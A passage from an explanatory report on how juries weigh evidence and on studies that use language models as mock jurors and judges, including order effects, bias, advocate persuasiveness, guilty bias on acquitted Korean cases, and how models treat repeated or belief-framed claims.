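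Lawyers often conclude that these instructions are useless. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review by Lieberman and Arndt, who found that most research shows that jurors don't follow them. Sklansky (2015) thinks this conclusion goes too far, and that the instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others. The meta-analysis is consistent with his view, because an instruction can reduce an effect without eliminating it. The reduction may not matter much to a defendant, however, if the remaining effect is enough to convict him.

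### Stories and the order of evidence

The story model, proposed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, explains several of these results. In this model, jurors combine the evidence with what they know about how people behave to build a story of what happened and why, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence. They then learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits the story. Jurors accept a story more readily if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent, and there is no other plausible story.

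In a 1988 experiment, Pennington and Hastie gave 130 students the evidence from a murder trial in which a man had stabbed another after a quarrel and pleaded self-defence. Everyone received the same evidence, but each side's evidence followed either the order of the events or the order in which the witnesses had appeared.

| Order of the prosecution's evidence | Order of the defence's evidence | Guilty of murder |
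| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Witnesses | 78% |
| Events | Events | 59% |
| Witnesses | Witnesses | 63% |
| Witnesses | Events | 31% |

The order of the evidence has nothing to do with whether the man committed murder, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Changing the order still shifted the conviction rate by 47 percentage points, because the side whose evidence was easier to follow as a story did better.

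The model may explain why people resist the traffic figures in the bus case, which give them no events to build a story from. It may also explain why jurors find it difficult to disregard evidence. By the time the judge excludes an item, they may have used it to interpret everything else, and they would have to rebuild the story without it. For example, a juror who tries to ignore a confession may already have taken a nervous answer as a sign of guilt because of it.

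People also use stories to fill gaps in the evidence. In the invoice file, a shared surname, round sums and a missing purchase order fit a familiar story about an employee paying a relative for work that nobody did. The story is coherent and covers everything in the file, but it has not been compared with other explanations. A juror or an auditor who has not considered that the relative might have been declared and paid a monthly retainer will not notice that the same facts fit another story. Pennington and Hastie's model describes how people reach verdicts, so it does not show that a complete story should convince them.

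### Written questions and other aids

If jurors settle on a story first and fit the law to it afterwards, it might help to make them take the legal steps in order. Judges in England and New Zealand often give juries a written list of questions, called a route to verdict or a question trail. Each question concerns one thing the prosecution has to prove, and the answer leads either to the next question or to a verdict. For the employee, the list might be:

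1. Are we sure that the supplier's invoices were false? If not, the verdict is not guilty.
2. Are we sure that the employee knew they were false? If not, the verdict is not guilty.
3. Are we sure that the employee intended to deceive the company? If not, the verdict is not guilty.

Chalmers and Leverick reviewed the research for the Scottish government in 2018. They found that such lists of questions, along with written and plainly worded directions, were among the more promising ways to help jurors understand and apply the law. The list makes it harder to skip a step. Someone who is confident of fraud because of the surname would get to the first question and find nothing in the file about whether the work took place.

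However, a list of questions does not help anyone judge how strong the evidence on each point is. Jurors who overrate an eyewitness can still answer "yes" when asked whether they are sure that she saw the defendant. Pawlenko's slides come closer to giving that help, because they taught people what to look for in the interview and the identification before the case began. Answering each question separately also brings back the conjunction problem, unless the last question is whether the jurors are sure of the whole accusation.

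### How far mock trials can be trusted

An experiment can show that changing a sentence in the jury instructions changes verdicts. Courts cannot learn this from their own records, because judges do not assign instructions at random and nobody can rerun a trial with a different instruction.

The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Cicchini and White's first group of jurors read 625 words of testimony and 850 words of closing argument, and in the second experiment the researchers replaced anyone who finished in under three minutes. Papailiou and colleagues used a longer and more realistic trial, but 143 of the 504 people who began the experiment dropped out, most of them during the video. The New Jersey instruction took up 43% of their trial. It would take up 1% of a 25-hour trial, where its effect might be much smaller.

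Most of these jurors also decided alone. Real jurors discuss the case, so one who remembers the instruction can correct the others, or a confident one can mislead them. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries that deliberated, from 1955 to 1999. It lists the definitions of key legal terms among the factors with consistent effects on verdicts, so instructions also matter when jurors deliberate.

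A deeper limitation is that an invented case usually has no true answer. Nobody robbed the shop in the New Jersey video, so its weak version has poor evidence but not an innocent defendant. Its false-alarm rate measures how often people convict when they should not be sure, unlike the false guilty rate, which counts convictions of people who did not do it. The two rates can differ because a badly run identification sometimes picks the right person. The experiment also depends on the researchers being right about which identification is strong. Decades of research on memory support their judgment here, but nobody has done comparable research on many other kinds of evidence.

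## Language models as jurors and judges

Researchers have repeated several mock-jury experiments with language models in place of people. A model can read the same trial hundreds of times with no memory of earlier readings, so an experimenter can change one detail and count how often the verdict changes. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school had ChatGPT, Grok and Claude serve as the jury in a mock robbery trial. It was a good public demonstration of the idea, but researchers can't tell from one staged trial what caused the verdict.

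### Two mock-jury experiments repeated with models

Sun, Zappala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, had three models judge a trial transcript that Fraser and colleagues had given to human mock jurors in 2023. The eight-page transcript, from a sexual assault case, included jury instructions, testimony, and opening and closing statements. Its 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the time between the event and the accusation (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic each judged every version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses. These were leading models in 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

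The models convicted in 21% of their responses and people in 49%, although the models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was higher, at about 64% against 59%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models required more proof, and a rough calculation supports this. People's estimates varied much more, so more of them were very high, which alone would produce some extra convictions. But if each group's estimates follow a bell curve and its members convict above a fixed threshold, that threshold was about 60% for people and 74% for the models. The models' threshold is closer to what the law requires, though still well below the 91% that follows from Blackstone's ratio.

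Details of the transcript also changed the models' verdicts.

| Change in the transcript | Odds of a guilty verdict multiplied by |
| --- | --- |
| Five accusers instead of one | 18.2 |
| Delay of 5 years instead of 35 | 1.6 |
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.6 |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 |

The defendant's race and job are irrelevant to whether he committed the assault. A long delay has some relevance because it may weaken a memory. The relevance of the number of accusers is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues call it a fallacy to infer guilt from repeated allegations, but accusations from five people who had never spoken to one another would be strong evidence. The usual legal objection is that jurors may give such evidence too much weight, as with other evidence of character. The 18-fold increase therefore doesn't by itself show that the models made a mistake. The human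 jurors also convicted more often when the defendant was White or had several accusers, while his job and the delay had no reliable effect on them.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. They reported no racial bias in the answers from GPT-4o and o1, and Claude mostly refused to choose. On social status, o1 consistently rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty, although the models had convicted the dentist slightly more often when they read one transcript at a time. Asking a model directly whether a detail matters is therefore a poor way to learn whether that detail affects its verdicts.

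Claude's estimates barely varied, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.7 points, compared with 22 to 32 for people. This consistency is an advantage only if the estimates are right. Nor are 32 readings by one model like readings by 32 jurors. They show precisely how the model reacts to this transcript, but not whether it would react the same way to another case.

*Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025), a second replication by the same six researchers, gave GPT-4o a case that rested on one bullet. A masked man had fired into the floor of a shop during a failed robbery. Two days later, police took a 9-millimetre pistol from the defendant during a routine traffic stop, and a firearms examiner compared it with the bullet. The study worded the examiner's conclusion in seven ways. Half the versions added a cross-examination,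 in which the examiner relied on personal judgment and claimed never to make errors. Separately, half included a 2016 report by the US president's science advisers that criticised the method. GPT-4o judged each of the 28 combinations 200 times, for a total of 5,600 judgments.

GPT-4o convicted in 9.4% of them, while people in the original experiment by Garrett and colleagues convicted in 50.4%. GPT-4o's average is misleading because nearly all its convictions came from the quarter of the judgments in which nobody criticised the evidence. It convicted in only 4 of 2,800 judgments with a cross-examination and 1 of 2,800 with the report. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, covers only the judgments in which nobody criticised the evidence.

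| Examiner's conclusion | People | GPT-4o, all versions | GPT-4o, evidence not criticised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconclusive | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Gun cannot be excluded | 39% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| Markings consistent, class characteristics in complete agreement | 55% | 6% | 24% |
| Match more likely than not | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Match, with no qualification | 61% | 12% | 49% |
| Match to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty | 55% | 19% | 73% |
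| Match, in the US Justice Department's wording | 62% | 19% | 76% |

For the two most emphatic wordings, GPT-4o convicted more readily than people did when nobody objected. It also convicted in 38% of judgments when the examiner said only that a match was more likely than not, which would meet the civil standard but not the criminal one.

The advisers' report explains why even the strongest wording should not have been enough. Only one properly designed study of the method existed, and its results were consistent with a false match in as many as 1 in 46 cases. At that rate, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of at most 46. For a match to raise the probability of guilt to 91%, the probability would already have to be about 18% before the comparison, but little connected the defendant with the shop except that he had a pistol of the same calibre. So GPT-4o was right to acquit after reading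 the report. It apparently did not know the material beforehand, since it correctly answered only 56% of 90 true-or-false questions about the report without seeing it, and 93% after reading it.

GPT-4o did better than the people in the original experiment, who hardly reacted to the cross-examination. However, none of the 28 versions contained strong evidence of guilt, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o recognised a good criticism or would have acquitted after any criticism. Testing this would require a version in which a lawyer makes similar complaints about a method known to be accurate.

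### The order of the evidence

Pennington and Hastie found that the order of the evidence affects people's verdicts. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). They used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charge, followed by a block of evidence pointing to guilt and a block pointing to innocence, in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or after each block. Each model gave 720 final ratings under the basic instructions. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had given 715 ratings of the same cases in an earlier study.

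People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating block came last. The table shows by how many points.

| | One rating at the end | Extra rating halfway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The extra rating made the order matter more, although it added no information. It also raised GPT-4o's final ratings whichever block came last. This is a problem for anyone who has a model work through a file in stages. If the auditing assistant is asked for a provisional opinion of the employee before it reads the explanation for the invoices, the request may affect the final report.

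Bessis and colleagues then tried adding one of three instructions: to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully and take time, or to be ready to justify the judgment from the case description. Asking for care reduced the order effect in GPT-4o by 0.32 points but made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its judgment increased the effect by 0.39 points. No instruction removed the effect from either model. GPT-5.2, the newer model, was much less sensitive to order, so better models may help more than better instructions. But the models had to answer with a bare number, so the experiment provides little information about what happens when a model first writes out an analysis of the evidence.

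### Defendants' statements and lawyers' arguments

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) studied how defendants' statements affect models' verdicts. The test set, JuryBench, contains 500 fictional, disputed American criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They judged each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, expressed remorse or tried to justify what had happened. Wu rated the severity of the 432,000 decisions from 0, for not guilty, to 15, for the gravest crimes.

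The statement did not change the severity of the verdict in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. When it did, it often made the verdict harsher. Average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models, though usually by less than half a point. It rose most in Qwen3, by 0.59, and fell most in Gemini 3 Flash, by 0.55. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs.

A harsher verdict after a statement isn't necessarily a mistake. In one JuryBench case, a woman says she reacted in terror when her partner came at her with a bottle. Her statement supports self-defence but also comes close to admitting that she stabbed him. Other reasons the models gave are more worrying. One simulated juror reversed the burden of proof by rejecting a self-defence claim because it "lacks corroborating evidence". American prosecutors generally have to disprove self-defence once there is some evidence for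 it.

The simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background fit their politics, and conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. Wu notes that studies of people have found similar patterns. But the models were told to play these characters, so the results partly measure how well they play a role and do not show that a model with no assigned politics would favour one kind of defendant.

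Lawyers' skill can matter more than a defendant's plea. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested the effect of advocates' skill using disputed questions of law, not fact. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so either side had a reasonable case. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty models or model settings then acted as judge, each time choosing between arguments by two different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half its cases if skill made no difference.

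The better advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this advantage is desirable, because a judge should respond to a better argument. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content mattered as well as style. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

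If skilled advocates rarely sway a judge, the judge may be unable to tell good arguments from bad. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 nano, a small model, was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill. But reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its decision in 58% of trials, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. When it read only an argument against its earlier view, it switched sides 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, seems to have had its own view. It changed its decision in 11% of trials when the order changed, and in 7% to 11% when it read only the opposing argument.

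### Verdicts on people whom courts acquitted

Most of these cases have no correct verdict to check a model against. Court records at least supply the verdict a judge reached after hearing the evidence. Researchers have used these records for years to train models that read the facts of a criminal case and predict the charge. In *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022), An, Huang and colleagues tested such models on case descriptions that no longer contained one of the elements of the crime. Most of the models still predicted guilt, having learned from data in which nearly every defendant was guilty.

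In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested newer models on 3,412 South Korean trial court judgments, including 2,121 acquittals. They count a verdict as falsely guilty when the model convicts someone whom the court acquitted. Some of those people may have committed the crime, but "not proved" can still be the right verdict.

The researchers' main model was Qwen-2.5, a small seven-billion-parameter model. Its false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 84.49%, even when it worked through the legal questions in order. A version fine-tuned to recognise innocence did hardly better, at 82.93%. The fine-tuned version's training included Chinese cases that a model had rewritten to make the defendant innocent, and its false guilty rate on similar cases was only 9.29%.

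The rewritten cases had probably taught the model the wrong lesson. In one of them, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, then locks her in because he is afraid someone will come in and hurt her. Jeong and Lee argue that such strained details let a model spot the innocent cases without learning to judge evidence. In a real acquittal, a passenger punches a driver by the roadside, they grapple and fall, and the passenger dies of a head injury. The account contains no similar detail to signal that the driver is innocent.

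The fine-tuned model also convicted only 49.88% of the Korean defendants whom courts had found guilty. It was therefore more likely to convict an acquitted person than a guilty one, which is worse than chance.

### Adding a defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee tried to correct this without further training. They had one model play both a judge and a defence lawyer, in the following steps.

1. The model extracts four things from the file: who acted, against whom or what, what they did, and what suggests their state of mind.
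2. As judge, it decides whether the conduct meets the definition of the offence.
3. As defence lawyer, it reads that decision and argues against it by quoting the file. It can also write "No Objection".
4. As judge again, it reads the first decision and the defence, and gives a final answer. Its instructions are to accept only those defence points that are consistent with the facts.
5. If it still finds that the defendant committed the offence, it repeats steps 2 to 4 for possible justifications such as self-defence, and then for personal responsibility, which covers matters such as insanity and age. It acquits as soon as one stage goes the defendant's way, and convicts only if none does.

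In one Korean case, a 76-year-old man lost money at cards, came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant, who suffered minor wounds. After somebody took the knife away, the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, and the man died. As judge, the model first decided that the danger had passed and the force was excessive. As lawyer, it pointed to facts that had been in the file from the start. The man had still been struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, who had called the police twice and asked them to hurry. The model then accepted self-defence.

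The procedure resembles the warning that Justice Cromwell favoured in *Villaroman*, because it makes the judge consider an innocent explanation before deciding. On the Korean cases, it reduced Qwen's false guilty rate to 16.69%, from 84.49% for the same model without the lawyer. This is a fairer comparison than the one Jeong and Lee make with the fine-tuned model's 82.93%. On a set of Chinese cases with rewritten acquittals, the false guilty rate fell from 53.21% to 10.71%, but the share of guilty defendants it acquitted rose from 3.93% to 33.93%.

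### Better judgment or a higher threshold

The lawyer could lower the false guilty rate by improving the model's discrimination or only by making it more sceptical. To distinguish between these, the table gives d′, the measure of discrimination from the juror experiments, for three small models, first without the lawyer and then with it. The values are calculated from Jeong and Lee's rates.

| Cases | Model | False guilty rate | Wrongful acquittals | d′ |
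| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese, first set | Qwen-2.5 | 53% → 11% | 4% → 34% | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| Chinese, second set | Qwen-2.5 | 56% → 23% | 6% → 22% | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| Korean | Qwen-2.5 | 84% → 17% | 10% → 31% | 0.3 → 1.5 |
| Korean | Llama-3.1 | 37% → 46% | 45% → 19% | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Korean | Gemma-2 | 90% → 30% | 1% → 36% | 1.0 → 0.9 |

On the first Chinese set, the lawyer changed the threshold for conviction but not how well guilty defendants were distinguished from innocent ones. Jeong and Lee likewise write that the lawyer "shifts where the decision boundary sits". They defend accepting more false acquittals in exchange for fewer false convictions because a court can correct a false acquittal but cannot undo a false conviction. Weighted by Blackstone's ratio, errors on this set fall by about three quarters, though acquitting everyone would reduce them further.

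The Korean results are more encouraging. Qwen's d′ rose from almost zero to 1.5, far more than a change in threshold could explain. Llama's d′ also improved, although adding a defence lawyer oddly made the model convict more often. Gemma mostly just became more reluctant to convict.

Even Qwen's improvement should be read with some caution. The model wrongly acquitted 404 guilty defendants in the Korean cases, 370 of them at the first stage. In about 68% of those 370, the model wrote that the conduct met the definition of the offence but then gave the opposite final label. The same error would have counted as a correct verdict if the court had acquitted the defendant. Courts may also describe the facts differently when they convict and when they acquit, and the model could have relied on those differences in wording. Comparing matched pairs of files would rule this out.

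Discrimination also improved without the lawyer. Jeong and Lee tested a debate between several copies of Qwen, none of them assigned to defend the accused. On the Korean cases, the debate had a false guilty rate of 42.95% but wrongly acquitted only 5.34% of guilty defendants, which gives a d′ of 1.8. With Qwen, the debate therefore discriminated better than the lawyer did, but the lawyer protected more innocent people. With Llama and Gemma, the debate discriminated less well than the lawyer, so neither method is clearly superior.

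Whether the lawyer takes a side seems to matter. When Jeong and Lee replaced it with a neutral critic on the second Chinese set, the false guilty rate was 56.40%, the same as with neither lawyer nor critic. A gentler lawyer had an intermediate effect on Qwen, lowering the false guilty rate to 31.07% on the first Chinese set and 58.84% on the Korean cases. Part of the lawyer's influence may come from the layout of the final prompt, which presents the model's own first decision as the prosecution's and puts the defence last. Bessis and colleagues found that GPT models gave more weight to whatever came last, and the order of the arguments also changed many decisions in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. Putting the defence first would be a simple way to check this.

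### Why some models acquit and others convict

GPT-4o acquitted most defendants in the mock trials, but Qwen convicted most of the Korean defendants who had been acquitted. Qwen's much smaller size may be one reason. Size and age cannot be the whole explanation, because two commercial models newer than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also convicted most of these defendants. Without the lawyer, the two models' false guilty rates were 59.71% and 76.75%, respectively. The lawyer lowered these rates only to 58.46% and 61.95%, so the lawyer's large effect on Qwen does not carry over to every model.

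Jeong and Lee blame the models' training texts. Written judgments mostly describe the facts as the prosecution saw them, to justify a conviction, and a model trained on many of them may learn to accept that account. This is plausible, but their results do not test it directly. Qwen already had a false guilty rate of 84.49% without special legal training, and fine-tuning left that rate almost unchanged. Its tendency to convict may instead have come from its general training text or from the way the researchers posed the question.

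The format of the cases probably explains more. In the mock trials, the models were told to apply the reasonable-doubt standard. In Sun and colleagues' transcript, the two sides also disagreed about what had happened. The Korean files instead present one account, based on the charges, under the heading of case facts. The judge's first prompt asks whether the conduct meets the definition of the crime and does not mention reasonable doubt. Someone who takes the account as given will often be right to answer yes, and has little reason to consider whether anyone has proved the account.

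Many of the Korean courts acquitted because the prosecution had not proved its case. The judges had heard the witnesses, while the models had only the written account. In such cases, a high false guilty rate may mainly mean that a model accepts what it reads. That is a serious fault in a system that reviews accusations, but a different one from misjudging evidence the model has seen.

The firearms experiment supports this explanation, because the model and the crime stayed the same. GPT-4o convicted in 76% of judgments when it read only the examiner's most persuasive conclusion and in none when it also read a cross-examination, so its caution depended on somebody raising the objection. An auditing assistant that receives a complaint about an employee, without the employee's reply or a stated standard of proof, is in much the same position as the models that read the Korean files.

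## Which cues move a model's judgment

The firearms experiment used a single case, but to learn which features of a file generally affect a model's judgment, researchers need many cases in which they can change one feature at a time. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 short scenarios for this purpose and asked 13 models 48 questions about each. They use "cue" for anything that might affect how far to trust a claim, including things that should affect it, such as a source's track record.

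### Swapping two track records

In one scenario, the question is whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Two observers recorded its location at 12:00, and they disagree. The text also includes each observer's accuracy on eight earlier reports that were checked. The first observer was right seven times and the second four times, no better than guessing between two answers.

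The model answers two questions in separate conversations: which observer has the better track record, and which location the evidence supports better. For the second question, it has to pick one location. A matched version of the scenario swaps the two track records and changes nothing else. The history-swap effect is the share of answers that agree with the second observer when he has the better record, minus the share that agree with him when he has the worse one. A model that ignores track records scores 0, and one that always follows the better observer scores 100.

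The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly matched scenarios. The last four columns show changes in each model's choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Names the better source | Track records swapped | Two original records instead of one | Later event instead of earlier | Order of the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
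| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

A model can recognise a cue without using it. All six models almost always named the better source, but they differed in how much this affected their choice. Swapping the sources' track records never changed the balance of Qwen3.8-27B's choices, while GPT-6 Sol sided with the better source every time.

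Two details weaken the contrast somewhat. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and the commercial models on their providers' settings, so the settings may explain part of the gap. The Qwen models also understood the track records less well than the first column suggests. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never correctly answered that their records were equal.

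A larger shift is not necessarily better, because these questions have no single right answer. In the swap scenarios, each observer's record shows only part of the binder's identifying label, so the record might be about a different binder. A model could reasonably distrust both observers and stay with the 10:00 record. Eight checked reports are also a small sample. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, seven correct reports out of eight imply an 80% chance that the next is right, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Four out of eight imply a 50% chance, a ratio of 1. If we ignore the 10:00 record and the incomplete label, the better observer's answer would then have an 80% probability of being right, which is enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction. We can't tell from GPT-6 Sol's choices whether it would have put that probability at 80% or 99%.

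It is easier to say how a model should react to two of the cues. In one set of scenarios, the new reports describe either 08:00 or 12:00. A report about 08:00 adds little once a trusted record gives the location at 10:00, so a large shift looks right, and Claude Opus 4.7's 25.3 points look low. The order of the text should have no effect, since every event keeps its stated time, but Qwen3.5-27B favoured whatever came last by 43.7 points, and InternVL3.5-14B favoured whatever came first by 39.4.

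A source that is no better than chance should have no effect either, even when it is the only one. In an experiment in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option questions after reading a hint. The hint described a predictor that is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Such a predictor names any given option 25% of the time whether or not that option is correct, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Both models still moved substantially towards its pick, even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that option out.

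### One source or several

In the scenarios on independence of evidence, two messages agree, and either each relays its own original record or both relay the same one. This difference moved GPT-5.4's judgments by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol could be counting one record relayed twice as two reports, but its small shift could also result from how heavily it relied on the observers' track records. These were either both good or both at chance level, and that difference moved its judgments by 94.3 points, apparently because it accepted nearly every report from good observers and rejected nearly every report from poor ones. Independence may have mattered little in either case, since a second report from someone who is guessing adds no evidence, and a single report from a good observer may be enough to decide a forced choice. GPT-6 Sol did respond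 to independence in a separate comparison, where replacing a shared record with two original ones moved its judgments by 42.3 points.

Some smaller models count copies of a report as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the news reports supplied. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

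| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 was reacting to the number of newspapers. When all three copies came from one paper, it accepted none of the claims.

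Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to have done best, but its answers are inconsistent. Three copies of a story should count for about as much as one report, and the model accepted 64% of the claims on one report. With the note, it accepted none and called 90% of them false, although reprinting a story is not evidence that the story is false. The note seems to have made the model distrustful, much as New Jersey's instruction did with jurors. When the model could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is much closer to "not proved".

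Experiments differ on how much repetition sways models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than new messages. But *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that two identical tables from one social media user could outweigh a conflicting table from a government source. Telling the models to consider credibility reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

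### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the cues the models had recognised. They added text, but no new evidence, just before the final question. The table gives the history-swap effect on all 500 scenarios.

| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
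| The relevant facts again, in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts as a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The structured record and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the rule, the model should consider each source's reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events took place. It should not treat repeated reports from the same underlying evidence as independent corroboration, or decide based on the order of the text alone. In the two larger models, restating the facts made track records affect their judgments, and organising the facts into a record added little. The rule had the largest effect.

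The smallest model, with nine billion parameters, ignored track records whatever the researchers added. But the rule made it more sensitive to whether two messages came from separate records, raising that effect from 36.2 to 58.2 points. An instruction that works in one model may therefore change a different behavior in another.

Irrelevant text alone had side effects, cutting the influence of text order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 16.0 but raising it in the smallest model from 16.7 to 34.9. The rule also reduced Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to when events happened from 82.3 points to 70.5, although the time of an event is probably the cue that most deserves attention.

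Because the questions have no right answers, these results can't show that the rule improved judgment. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a test in which the correct probability is known. Two sources each send three reports on a yes-or-no question. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt states how much reports from the same source share their errors. The researchers then told models to count only the earliest report from each source.

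That instruction is correct if a source's later reports are copies, but it discards evidence if the errors in its reports are independent. Suppose the starting odds are even and all six reports are positive. Each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. Six of them give odds of about 41 to 1, a probability of 98%, while counting one per source gives 78%.

When errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instructed rule in all 744 cases, which moved their answers away from the correct probability. Their average squared error rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error built into the rule, so their answers without it must have been nearly perfect. The typical error with the rule was about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna, which followed the rule in only 165 cases, became slightly more accurate. A legal rule can fail in the same way if a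 model told to distrust repeated accounts doesn't check whether they really are repetitions. Testers who measure only whether the model follows the rule will miss the loss of accuracy.

### Beliefs and the words that express them

If the employee in the invoice file sincerely believed that the supplier had done the work, she did not commit fraud, even if the invoices were false. A model that judges such a case has to distinguish what someone believed from what is true.

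*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can tell fact from belief. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes people use. The correct answer is 10%, but ChatGPT responds that the idea is a myth.

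The published version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. For a third person's belief ("Mary believes that..."), the drop was only 1.6% in these newer models, compared with 15.5% in older ones. An auditor's file mostly concerns what other people believed, so newer models should show little of this weakness there. It is more likely to appear when an employee describes her own mistaken belief to the assistant.

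Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found a likely cause, which is that the models were judging whether the claim was true. When phrases such as "I believe" or "I think" introduced a false claim, the models acknowledged the belief 48.3% of the time. Telling them not to check facts raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models were therefore able to acknowledge these beliefs but often did not, much like the Qwen models that recognised a better track record but ignored it.

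The way a person words a claim can also affect whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts that models tend to answer correctly, replaced each with a falsehood, such as London being the capital of France, and worded each falsehood in 19 ways. For each of 16 models of up to 30 billion parameters, they analysed only the facts it got right without the false statement. They counted a model as persuaded if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one after being given the false statement.

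Commands such as "Remember that...", formal language, appeals to authority and sentences addressed to a child persuaded the models more than average. Reports of someone's belief, hedged statements and questions persuaded them less. An appeal to a reference book has some value as evidence, and a hedge is a fair reason to doubt a claim. But formal language is easy to produce, so a model could trust an official-sounding memo more than its contents justify. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models were generally harder to persuade.

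Every statement in this test was false, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the user. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would accept a true correction. Some of the apparent mistakes are also debatable. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was among the more persuasive forms, but a model that then answers as though London were the capital may be doing what the prompt asked.

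Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the strength of the evidence and not just its wording. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with evidence that contained the right answer and came from either an authoritative source or an anonymous post. They also compared detailed with vague evidence, recent with older findings, and controlled experiments with casual observation. Both models stated more confidence when the evidence was stronger, as they should, but their accuracy did not always improve.

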